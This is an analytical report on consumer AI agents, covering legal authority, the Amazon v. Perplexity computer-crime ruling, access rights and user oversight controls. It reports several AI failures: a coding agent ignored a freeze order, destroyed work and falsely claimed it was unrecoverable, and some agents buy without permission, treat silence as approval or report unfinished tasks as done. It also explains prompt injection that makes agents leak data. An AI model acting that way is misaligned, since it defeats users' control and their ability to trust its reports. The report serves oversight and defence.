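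A user's signature on a mandate proves that the user approved it, but not that it matches what the user asked for. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) nevertheless argues that the chain of mandates "directly answers" the questions of authorization and authenticity. AP2 describes authenticity as whether a request reflects the user's true intent. A signature cannot establish this, because the agent drafts the mandate after working out what the user wants, and the specification explicitly leaves that step out. For example, if the user asks for somewhere quiet, the agent might draw up a list of approved hotels that includes one above a nightclub. If the user recognises none of the names and signs, the record will still prove that the user approved the list.

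Having the agent repeat the request back will catch some of these mistakes, but it works less well for omissions. A user who hasn't thought about refunds will see nothing wrong with "three nights in Lisbon, up to $450". Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, makes a narrower claim for Verifiable Intent, a companion standard from Mastercard and Google, describing it as evidence of "what the user actually approved". This is more accurate, provided that users can approve something without reading it.

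A detailed record could count against the user. If a standard form has a box for refundable rooms and the user leaves it empty, the hotel can argue that the user did not care whether the room was refundable. But people leave boxes empty for many reasons, including haste.

### When the agent clicks "I agree"

To complete the booking, the agent ticked a box accepting the hotel's conditions, which the user never saw. Stern and Greenwood consider it well settled in the United States that software can form contracts for its users under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. A contract can therefore exist even if no person read it. But a rule about forming contracts does not show that the user authorised every clause.

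In Europe, according to Rida, software has no will of its own in law, so the person who consents is always a human being. The contract binds the user only if the agent acted within its authority and the seller followed the rules for online contracts. Those rules require information beforehand, a chance to correct mistakes and a final confirmation. If the agent went beyond clear instructions, the user can generally refuse the contract, unless the agent had apparent authority. The user can also challenge the contract on ordinary grounds, such as mistake or fraud.

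On this view, the hotel's ordinary conditions probably bind the user. Nobody can book the room without accepting them, so telling the agent to book implies permission to accept rules about check-in times or damage to the furniture. People who book for themselves rarely read the conditions either, and it would be odd if using an agent freed the user from terms that bind everyone else.

A clause that enrols the guest in a travel club at $30 a month is different, because joining a club isn't part of booking a room and the user gave no sign of wanting to join. The hotel would also find it hard to claim apparent authority, since an agent sent to book a room doesn't look like one sent to take out subscriptions. The hotel might reply that the agent processed the whole text, including the clause, and that the law often treats what an agent learns as known to its principal. That rule is reasonable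 for a human assistant, who would be expected to mention the fee, but it is harder to accept when the software extracted only the room price.

Rida also argues that courts should judge the transaction by what an ordinary human consumer could be expected to notice, rather than hold people with agents to a higher standard because they have expert help. If the seller's page was designed to push visitors into clicking, the design may itself break European rules on deceptive interfaces.

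The non-refundable rate is a less clear case than the check-in times or the travel club, because it is a normal part of hotel booking but also affects what the user gets for the money. The stronger the case that an ordinary traveller would want to know about a term before paying, the weaker the case that the user gave permission to accept it with a short instruction.

### When a web page redirects the agent

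An agent can also receive instructions from someone who has no right to give them. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in a web page, email or document that the agent will read, hoping the model will treat it as a command. This can work because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of the page as text, and does not reliably tell them apart. Ibrahim and Li mention hidden instructions that make an agent send out private data.

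Such an act has no express or implied authority. The user did not ask for it, and the page's author cannot give permission on the user's behalf. But it may look like any other act by the agent, because the agent uses the same login and card.

Whether a seller can rely on that appearance depends on what the seller knew. Rida notes that in most European civil law, authority fails if the other side knew that the agent was abusing it. A seller who planted the text therefore can't hold the user to the resulting purchase. An innocent seller who was paid for an order caused by someone else's text has a better argument, because the user did give the agent a working card. The later section on payments covers whether the user or the innocent seller bears the loss.

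Signed mandates limit the damage. If the user has approved three hotels and a maximum of $450, the payment companies should reject a transfer of $2,000 to a stranger, regardless of what the agent has read. But text that steers the agent towards the most expensive of the three hotels would pass every check. The mandate also doesn't restrict what the agent does with an email account it can use. Ibrahim and Li conclude that written warnings to the model cannot reliably prevent these attacks once an agent has powerful tools, so designers should give it no more access than the task needs. For the Lisbon trip, that could mean a card limited to $450 and no access to email.

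### Does agency law fit AI agents?

Stern and Greenwood argue for using agency law on practical grounds, because courts know it well and it gives users someone to pursue. The software can't be anyone's agent in law, but the provider that operates it might be. The user would then be the principal, and the provider would owe them a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act in their best interests. Some providers' terms of service already declare such a relationship. Rida similarly holds that existing European law can deal with AI agents without treating them as legal persons.

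*Agents Aren't Agents* objects that the law of agency was made for human beings. It restrains people's self-interest with the threat of lawsuits and lost licences, but these threats can't deter software, which has no property and feels no fear. Programming software to behave dutifully doesn't give it a legal duty. It also takes instructions from several companies besides the user, and the developer's instructions can override the user's for safety reasons. Under agency law, an agent normally serves only one principal unless everyone concerned consents.

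The paper adds that the roles can be unclear. Someone who asks Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a flight for under $300 may feel that it is working for them, but in law they are at best a third party dealing with the airline's agent.

The best reply is that agency law serves two separate purposes. The first is to decide what a principal permitted and when others can rely on it. A court decides this by looking at the user's instruction and what the hotel had reason to believe, so it doesn't matter whether the software can understand a duty. The second is to keep agents faithful, which does require someone who can be sued, and the provider can be. The two sides are closer than the title *Agents Aren't Agents* suggests, because the paper itself concludes that the only plausible arrangement is to make the provider the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

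The objection still applies to implied authority, which normally depends on what the agent reasonably understood the principal to want. A court cannot question software about its understanding, but it could ask what a sensible person would have understood from the same instruction and stored information. This test works for an instruction about Lisbon and a list of past bookings. It works less well if the agent drew its conclusion from ten years of email that no human assistant would have read.

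The other difficulty is more serious, because providers write their own terms. Stern and Greenwood note that a provider may prefer to call itself an independent contractor because a legal agent's duties are so demanding. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that terms of service can also cap what users may claim or send them to private arbitration. Agency law protects the people an agent deals with as well as the principal, and it holds principals to authorised acts even when they dislike them. A user could therefore be bound to the hotel by the rules that protect third parties, but have little claim against the provider under the rules that protect principals. Closing that gap would take rules that a provider cannot remove in its terms of service.

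## Attribution: whose act it is when an agent uses a website

Attribution means deciding whose act, in law or morals, an agent's act counts as. For example, a user can authorise an agent to shop on a website whose owner has barred agents. If the agent uses the site anyway, the party who entered against the owner's wishes could be the user, who gave the instruction, or the provider, whose software determined the clicks.

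In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that when an AI agent used a website, the act was probably the user's. It was the first federal appeals court to apply computer-crime law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The case, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* (No. 26-1444), concerned Comet, the browser whose users appear in the earlier figures on delegation.

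### How Amazon came to sue Perplexity

The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity began before Comet. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that in November 2024 an earlier Perplexity tool, Buy with Pro, placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. The law firm Ropes & Gray says Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Comet came out in July 2025 with an optional agent called the Assistant. Amazon says it detected the agent in August and alleges that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection.

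Much of the dispute was about how the Assistant identified itself to Amazon. A browser sends each website a user-agent string, a short label that names the software. Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. The complaint, parts of which Educated Guesswork reproduces, alleges that Comet's agent identified itself as Google Chrome. In a letter of 31 October, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising its agents and to keep them out of the store.

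Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November, calling it an intruder that used "code rather than a lockpick" (MLex, *Amazon files US suit accusing Perplexity AI of disguising AI agent browser*, 2025). Perplexity replied that users' login details stayed on their devices and that Amazon cared more about showing them advertisements (Insurance Journal, 2025).

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and on a similar California statute. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, but it also lets victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a victim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or beyond what was authorized, and obtained information by doing so. The victim must also prove a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

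On 9 March 2026 a federal district court in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that restrains a defendant while the case continues. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity had accessed password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* The account holders had agreed to the access, but that made no difference to the court. Starting 17 March, the order would have barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of the store, but the Ninth Circuit put it on hold during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

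### Why the panel held that the user accesses Amazon

The result depended heavily on how Comet works. Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a desk lamp on Amazon:

1. The browser, running on the user's own computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back an instruction, such as which link to select.
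4. The Assistant follows the instruction in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the three judges found the clearest account of this in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Mozilla and others, and that the brief's account matched how both companies described their systems.

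The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the panel read "whoever" to mean a person. The federal definition it cited covers individuals and companies but does not mention software. The panel reasoned that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person", so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.

This step does not clear Perplexity, because the same definition counts a company as a person, and a person can use a tool to break into a computer. The panel therefore also had to decide who was using this tool to enter Amazon's computers.

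The panel took the meaning of "access" from *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision. *Van Buren* held that people who may use a computer exceed their authorization when they take information from parts of it that are closed to them, but not when they look up permitted information for an improper purpose. Under that decision, to access a computer means to enter it or a particular part of it. The user's browser enters Amazon's system in this sense. Perplexity receives pictures of what the browser has already displayed and returns instructions, which the panel did not regard as entry. It concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the Assistant's help.

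The California statute defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. The panel held that it still applies only to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this was again the user. That conclusion fits the California statute less well, because a broad definition of access could easily cover both the user, who causes the shopping trip, and Perplexity, whose instructions cause the particular clicks.

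The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the accused's favour. Amazon's interpretation could have made criminals of the people who used the Assistant, which the panel considered far removed from the law's purpose of stopping hackers.

The most awkward precedent was the Ninth Circuit's own decision in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's social media accounts, and its users had willingly shared their Facebook logins. It continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop. The court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users have consented, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. The district court had applied this rule to Comet, treating Amazon's letter as ending any permission Perplexity could claim through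 its users.

The appeals panel distinguished the two cases by how each company's system worked. It also noted that the earlier court had focused on authorization and had assumed, with little analysis, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook. A third case, *Meta v. BrandTotal*, involved a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

| Case | What the product did | How it reached the website | Result under the CFAA |
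|---|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | Caused messages to be sent on Facebook | The company's own systems acted on Facebook directly | The company was liable |
| *BrandTotal* | Passively collected data from pages the user had opened | The user's browser fetched the pages | The extension did not access Meta's servers |
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* | Navigated the store at the user's direction | The user's browser fetched the pages, following instructions from Perplexity | The company probably did not access Amazon |

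*Power Ventures* therefore remains good law. If a court finds that the provider is the one accessing a website, the user's permission will not override the website's refusal.

The panel also weighed the harm to each side. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for a shopper, but the panel found the evidence for this weak and abstract. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns did not persuade the panel either. The panel added that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and hold back a new technology, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

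### What the ruling leaves open

The August decision vacated the injunction and returned the case to the district court. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary order, the panel decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. Its holding concerns only the meaning of "access" in two statutes. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel's disclaimer: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the Assistant's actions on other grounds, including tort (the law of civil wrongs).

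According to a footnote, Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. This qualification is substantial, as the dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a data company that had collected public LinkedIn profiles, shows. The Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data was not access without authorization under the CFAA. The district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

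The ruling also has a drawback for users. If they are the ones accessing Amazon, Amazon can hold them to its terms, which may forbid agents. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring computer-crime claims against shoppers. The panel's appeal to lenity suggests that courts would resist such claims. Goldman also worries that ordinary people might have to research whether each website allows their software before they visit. The section on moral responsibility discusses whether someone who ignores a ban on agents deserves blame.

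Goldman also doubts that the line between user and provider will stay where the panel drew it. In a 2007 case, Ticketmaster successfully sued RMG, which, as he understands the facts, supplied ticket brokers with software for buying up scarce seats. The brokers ran the software, but RMG relayed their requests through many internet addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Under the reasoning in the Amazon case, Ticketmaster might have had a complaint only against the brokers. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users. A provider that does enough will become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much help that takes.

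### The case since August

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had failed to defer to the district court's findings of fact and had refused to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision, according to MLex (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon says that Perplexity's own servers contradicted what the company had told the judges. It has yet to prove this, but the ruling depends on a specific account of which computers do what, so new evidence about that account could change the result.

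Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss the new complaint at a hearing on 20 November. Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that the judge indicated at least one claim, about the acts of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. That claim would avoid the question of attribution, since an employee who enters Amazon's store for the company isn't a customer using a tool. By 1 December the judge had trimmed the lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Surviving a request for dismissal means only that a claim can continue. News coverage up to that date does not mention an appeal to the Supreme Court.

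### Agents that run on the provider's servers

Muse and dots normally use a browser on their provider's computers. If a Muse user asks for a desk lamp, a machine in Meta's cloud requests the shop's pages. This arrangement lacks the fact that distinguished Comet from *Power Ventures*. Ropes & Gray and Cooley both warn that the result could be different if a provider's servers contact a website directly.

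A provider could still argue that the user is the one who accesses the site. Like the Assistant, a cloud agent is not a person and acts on a user's request. Goldman mentions a copyright case about Cablevision, which offered a video recorder as a remote service. The court held that customers made the recordings because they pressed the button. By analogy, a Muse user who asks for the lamp is the one accessing the site, and it should not matter who owns the computer.

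The analogy is imperfect because a Cablevision customer chose a particular programme to record, whereas the person who wants a lamp chooses a goal and the provider's model decides which pages to open and what to do on each. Perplexity's servers supplied those decisions for Comet too, but the panel could point to the user's computer as the place where entry happened. If entry didn't happen there, a court would have to decide whether giving a goal is enough to make someone the person who enters.

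Under current law, a provider with a cloud agent faces a considerably greater risk, especially once a website's operator has told it to stop. The panel's worry about criminalizing users would matter less if the court treated the provider as the only one accessing the site.

This makes the location of the browser matter more than it should. When the same model carries out the same request to a dot, the access might count as the user's if the browser runs on the user's laptop and as OpenAI's if it runs in the cloud, and the user may not know which computer the dot is using. Whose machine enters a system is a poor general guide to who is acting, though it makes some sense to ask under the CFAA, which is a law against break-ins.

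The result could also change if an agent acts more autonomously. The panel stressed that the Assistant cannot operate wholly independently, because it needs the user's direction as well as Perplexity's instructions. If an agent detects a price cut and opens the shop's website unprompted, that act is less closely connected to anything the user said. The user may have permitted it in general terms, perhaps months earlier. It remains undecided how specific the user's direction has to be.

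### How services keep agents out

Amazon was able to block Meta's agent, Muse, without first winning its lawsuit. It began doing so on 20 September, the night before it filed the amended complaint, after Meta had declined to remove Amazon from the product. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking the conditions they had agreed to.

Amazon objects that Meta never announced that Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to capture and keep customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse cannot see passwords. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that these complaints are about Meta, while the conditions Amazon invoked are an agreement with the shopper.

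A website can also post a public file called robots.txt, which lists automated visitors by name and sets out which pages each may fetch, though software can ignore it. On 22 September, Amazon used its file to tell 99 named agents, including one that Google uses for shopping, to stay out of the whole site. Muse was not among them, because Meta had published no name for it. Meta has said that Muse's visits appear as the user's own activity.

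A service that can recognise an agent can block it by technical means without the software's cooperation. It can reject the agent's requests, limit how many pages a visitor may load, or require an extra check before login. The Ninth Circuit's decision does not forbid this. A user may therefore be unable to send an agent to Amazon even if the law treats the user as the one accessing the site.

### The argument for a right to delegate access

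Perplexity presents the dispute as one about what its users are entitled to do. It has argued that the district court's approach would let any platform block outside agents regardless of users' wishes, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. The August ruling limits one way of enforcing a ban but gives users no right to have their agents admitted. A right to delegate access would do that. The argument for it has four premises:

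1. The user may use the service. An Amazon customer may log in, compare lamps and buy one.
2. People may generally do through someone else what they may do themselves. The customer could ask a friend to order the lamp.
3. An agent that stays within its authority does only what the user could have done.
4. A service that accepts an act from the user needs a good reason to refuse the same act when an agent performs it.

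If all four are true, a service may not exclude an agent merely because it is an agent.

The first premise is open to dispute because the customer's permission comes from the service. Amazon can reply that it only ever admitted people who shop for themselves or with software it has approved. A defender of the right therefore has to argue that some permissions should hold even when the contract forbids them, as is already the case in consumer law for certain rights that sellers cannot remove.

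The second premise has familiar exceptions. A gym member cannot send a friend to use the pool, and a student cannot send one to sit an exam, because it matters who turns up. It rarely matters to a shop who places the order, so the premise is fairly safe for ordinary purchases. It is less safe for a dating site, where other members expect to be talking to the person in the photograph.

The services' strongest objections are to the third premise, which treats the agent's visit as equivalent to the user's.

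### The services' case: security, cost and investment

An agent that can log in to a user's account gives attackers another way into it. A provider that stores passwords for millions of people is an attractive target for thieves, and a prompt injection may redirect an agent that is already logged in. In its request for a rehearing, Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences". Amazon has a point, since a shop sees every account and can notice patterns that no single user would. But its evidence did not convince the panel. The dangers also vary with the agent's design, and they are a clearer reason to require agents to identify themselves and use limited credentials than to exclude all agents.

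Agents can also be expensive for websites to serve. An agent that checks the prices of fifty lamps every morning loads thousands of pages a year, while a person might load a dozen. Amazon said in its complaint that it had to build new systems to filter out Comet's traffic. Much of that expense came from finding an agent that did not identify itself, so it is a poor guide to what Amazon would spend to serve one that did.

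The objection about investment is more serious. Amazon earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, largely from sponsored listings in search results. Its store also lets people use product pages, reviews and a search engine for free. An agent uses all of these for the user and can ignore the sponsored listings. If services had to admit every agent for free, they would have less reason to maintain the features that make agents useful, or they would recover the lost revenue through higher fees and prices.

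Suppose a shopper's visit earns a store $3 in commission and $1 from advertising, while an agent's visit earns only the $3 but saves the user time worth $5. The store loses $1 by letting the agent in, but everyone could gain if the agent's provider paid the store $2 for entry and charged the user $3. A store with the right to refuse agents can demand such a payment, but if users have a right to delegate, the store absorbs the loss unless the law lets it charge. The agent gets in under both rules, so the choice between them mainly determines who pays.

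That conclusion depends on the two sides being able to agree, and often they can't. A small shop cannot negotiate with every provider. A store that everyone needs can demand nearly the whole $5, leaving the provider little money to develop the agent. And a store with its own agent may refuse a price it would otherwise accept, to keep a rival away from its customers.

Amazon is in this last position. Besides its shopping assistant, it has developed a feature called Buy For Me, which lets people shop from other brands inside its app. Amazon says publicly that apps that buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' choice whether to take part, as food delivery apps should with restaurants. This principle is fair for a restaurant that has many competitors and may not want its food delivered cold, but it is harder to accept from a store that sells its own version of the service it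 refuses.

These objections are weaker against the fourth premise than against the third. Security, cost and lost revenue are good reasons to impose conditions, such as identification, a limit on requests or a modest fee, and sometimes to refuse a particular agent. They do not justify refusing all agents regardless of how they behave. Shopify's rule that a person must review the purchase is one such condition. The case for a conditional right is strongest where the user cannot easily go elsewhere, as with a bank that holds their savings or an energy supplier that holds their records, and weakest where the site is one of many similar shops.

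Providers also have more reason to meet the conditions if the right exists. A service can block an agent that identifies itself, so as long as services may ban all agents, providers have a reason to disguise theirs. Perplexity would have had much less to lose by labelling Comet's agent honestly if Amazon had been required to admit agents that met its conditions.

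## Oversight: the controls a user can keep

If an agent's visit to a website can count as the user's own act, as the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet suggests, the user has good reason to keep some control over the agent. Oversight is a person's ability to know what an agent is doing and to prevent, stop or reverse it. A user can exercise oversight before, during or after a task. For the Lisbon booking, the user could cap the payment at $450 before the agent starts, turn down the room when the agent asks for approval, or cancel the next morning if the hotel allows it.

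### Before the agent acts

Permissions determine which accounts, websites and functions an agent can use. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that a Muse user can limit a permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. In ChatGPT Work's cloud browser, users can allow or block individual websites, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

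Permissions limit an agent even when nobody is watching it. An agent without permission to send email can't send any, even if it misunderstands its user or reads a malicious instruction on a web page. Permissions can also limit what an agent reads, which approval steps often don't. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* describes a fault, first reported by Reuters, in which Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. An approval step for purchases and outgoing emails would not have caught this, because Muse was not buying anything or sending email. Most of the faults in the Reuters report apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed.

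But permissions are coarse, and one that covers hotel bookings covers non-refundable rooms too.

A provider can also remove an ability for all users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bars its browser agent from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting files, whatever settings the user chooses, according to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Such restrictions may not last. In July 2026 OpenAI told users to use its cloud browser only on public websites that required no sign-in or payment. By November the browser could sign in to accounts and, with the user's confirmation, make payments.

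A restriction protects the user only if something enforces it. UT Austin's *Authorization boundaries*, a set of lecture slides, examines an accident in which a coding agent destroyed months of someone's work despite an order to freeze changes. The order was only text, which the model could ignore. The slides recommend a check in ordinary code that rejects the forbidden request. A user who types "don't spend more than $450" is also giving a written instruction that the model could ignore.

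A spending limit enforced by the payment company works even if the model fails to follow instructions. The signed mandates described earlier are one way to set such a limit. A $450 limit would block a second booking at $438 if it applied to the whole trip, but not if it applied to each payment separately. Neither kind of limit can stop a bad purchase whose price is within the limit.

Some agents also show the user a plan to review before starting. In Gemini in Chrome, the user reads the plan and clicks a button to begin, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. The older version of Claude's side panel lists the websites Claude intends to use and the approach it will take. Once the user approves, Claude can work independently within that plan, though it still asks before sensitive steps such as downloading a file.

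Reviewing the agent's plan is a good way to catch misunderstandings early, such as a search for the wrong month, but it can't reveal what the agent hasn't found out yet. The plan for Lisbon might be "search for rooms under $450, choose the best one, book it", and at that point neither the user nor the agent knows the cancellation policy of the hotel the agent will choose.

### While the agent is working

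At an approval step, the agent must wait for the user to say yes, so the software has to recognise which clicks need approval. This is easy for websites, which can be checked against a fixed list. According to 9to5Google, before Gemini in Chrome opens a page, it compares the site with a list of sensitive ones, such as those for banking or medical records. Purchases are harder to recognise, because a button labelled "Continue" might open another form or charge the card. Before a purchase, the agent "will try to pause", but Google lists buying something without the user's permission among the mistakes the agent could make.

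Meta gives the decision to a second system, called Sentinel. It runs separately from Muse on the same cloud computer, and nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel allows it. Sentinel can approve an action, block it or refer it to the user. This helps against prompt injection, since an attacker who has misled Muse still has to get past Sentinel. But Sentinel can also misjudge which actions are sensitive.

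An approval should also apply only to the exact act the user saw. Suppose the user approves a room at $438, but the hotel has meanwhile changed the rate or the conditions. The UT Austin lecture recommends tying each approval to a digest, a short code that software computes from the prepared request. If any detail changes, the code no longer matches, and the agent has to ask again.

A user may not answer an agent's request. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, now withdrawn, could sometimes go ahead when it asked for feedback and got none, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. An agent should not treat silence as approval. OpenAI's current cloud browser pauses when it needs confirmation.

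Live viewing lets the user follow the agent's work. Muse's user can see its browser, and Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, has a panel that shows completed, current and planned steps. A user who is watching can notice that the agent has opened the wrong hotel's website before the agent reaches an approval step. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes that agent's "watch mode", which required the user to supervise it on certain sites.

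A user who watches the whole booking saves much less time by delegating it. Watching also fails when the agent runs several steps together too quickly for anyone to follow.

A user watching the agent can stop it or take over its browser if they see a mistake. But according to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark may continue a task in a different browser or with another tool after the user stops its web browsing. To cancel the task altogether, the user has to press a separate stop button in Spark's text box. Google also warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, they may be unable to stop an unintended action.

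### After the act

A log helps the user find out what happened, but logs differ in what they record. Chrome's browsing history marks the websites that Gemini visited. That would show that the agent opened the hotel's site, but not which conditions it accepted there. The ChatGPT agent kept screenshots until the user deleted the conversation, and these could have shown the cancellation policy if it was on the screen. Meta promises that Muse will provide an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do.

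The source of the record also matters. In the accident that the UT Austin lecture examines, the only record was the agent's account. The agent wrongly claimed that nobody could restore the lost work. Google warns that Gemini may report a task as done when it isn't. For the Lisbon booking, the hotel's confirmation email is better evidence than the agent's message, because the hotel has to provide the room.

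Few users will read a log every day, so they also need notices. If a notice reads "I booked a non-refundable room for $438," the user learns of the problem too late to get the money back. If the room were refundable until Friday, a notice on Monday would leave plenty of time to cancel.

Users often can't fully undo what an agent has done. When Spark changes something in a Google service such as Calendar, its confirmation includes a link the user can follow to correct the change by hand. The user can move a meeting back to its old slot, but colleagues may already have rearranged their afternoons. For purchases, the Link wallet that Muse can pay with covers returns without a fee and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. This helps with unwanted shoes, but a hotel night can't be returned after the date has passed.

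### What current agents ask by default

Four widely available agents have different default limits. The table shows these limits as the providers described them between August and November 2026.

| Agent | What needs approval by default | What the user can loosen | What stays restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Sensitive acts, such as purchases and sending email | Lower-risk tasks, which the user can authorise in advance | Meta says Muse cannot buy anything or send an email without approval |
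| ChatGPT Work's cloud browser | Each new website; bookings, payments and other acts that are hard to reverse or create a commitment | Approval for new websites, even for all of them at once | Allowing a website does not remove approval for consequential acts |
| Claude in Chrome (newer side panel) | Entering sensitive information, granting authorisations, and anything Claude's safety check refers to the user | The pauses and the safety check, by choosing "Skip all approvals" | No purchases, new accounts or permanent deletions |
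| Gemini in Chrome | Starting a task, sending messages, submitting forms, changing data, scheduling events, opening sensitive financial or health sites | Sign-in requests, if the user lets Gemini sign in to a site with a saved password | The user may have to complete payments, accept terms and create accounts personally |

Anthropic asks for the fewest approvals by default but also has the most prohibitions. In the newer side panel, Claude checks its own actions for safety and usually continues without asking. If the check repeatedly blocks its actions, Claude goes back to asking about every step. Users can instead choose to approve each action, which Anthropic suggests considering for work that involves money, important files or messages in the user's name.

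"Skip all approvals" removes both the pauses and the automatic check. The side panel remembers the user's choice of mode, so someone who picks this one for an afternoon of copying addresses will still have it the following week. Anthropic's guide describes the mode as one in which Claude never pauses to ask, but later lists entering sensitive information among the acts that need explicit permission in every mode. Because these statements conflict, users who want to be asked before Claude enters sensitive information can't safely rely on the list.

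For the Lisbon booking, Claude can compare the rooms but has to leave the payment to the user. Muse and ChatGPT can pay once the user approves, so what the user learns depends largely on what the approval request includes. Gemini may ask the user to take over to accept the terms and pay. This is slower, but the user sees the hotel's own page, which is more likely to include the cancellation policy than a short summary is.

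A setting helps only users who know about it. When Muse reached the UK in November 2026, regulators advised users to check which tasks it may carry out without approval, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The DRCF wants clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for approval. OpenAI's test of whether an action is hard to reverse or creates a commitment is reasonable, but the model still has to determine whether clicking a particular button meets it.

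### When an approval is more than a formality

Asking for approval gives the user real control only if they know what is about to happen, understand it, have time to consider it and can change the outcome. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, used similar language when it told Meta that people must be able to "meaningfully understand and control" how Muse uses personal data (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026).

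Each condition can fail while the others hold:

- *Knowledge* fails if the agent treats silence as a yes, or if its software doesn't recognise the final payment button.
- *Understanding* fails if the screen asks only "Submit this form?" and leaves out what the form contains. OpenAI's desktop app does better with sensitive data, since it explains what it will share, where it will send it and why, according to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*.
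- *Time* fails if the hotel holds the price for ten minutes and the request arrives while the user is in a meeting.
- *Power to change the outcome* fails if the agent has already entered a friend's passport number on the hotel's website when it asks about the payment. The user can refuse to pay, but the hotel may already have the number.

Suppose the Lisbon user sees a screen with the hotel's name, the dates, the price of $438, and buttons to approve or decline. The cancellation terms are behind a link marked "details". The user knows that a booking is about to happen, has all evening to decide, and can decline. The user would probably notice if the agent had chosen the wrong dates or city.

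The user's approval is meaningful for the price and the dates, but the screen still gives them no real control over the refund, because they don't know they are giving it up. They could open the link, but they have no particular reason to. ChatGPT Wallet's confirmation screen would have the same problem unless its item description mentioned the cancellation policy.

One more line would fix it: "Non-refundable. The same room with free cancellation costs $448." This tells the user about the restriction and the alternative within the $450 limit. Without the second sentence, a user might assume every room at this price was non-refundable.

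If the screen showed every condition in the hotel's terms, the important line would be hard to find among rules about parking and towels. The provider has to choose what to show. Good candidates are terms that could cost the user a lot and that the user would not expect from their request.

### When is it worth asking?

Every approval request takes some of the user's attention. A simple rule, offered here as an illustration and not taken from any source, compares that cost with the losses that the request prevents. An approval step is worth having when

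p × L × d > c

where *p* is the chance that the user doesn't want the act, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *d* is the chance that the user catches the problem at the approval step, and *c* is the cost of asking.

Suppose 2% of an agent's hotel bookings are unwanted and each unwanted booking costs the user $438. Without an approval step, the average loss is $8.76 per booking. With one, the user spends a minute checking each request, which they value at $0.50. The step saves about $7.01 per booking if the user catches 80% of the unwanted ones, but only $0.44 if they catch 5%, slightly less than the cost of checking. It breaks even when the user catches about 5.7%.

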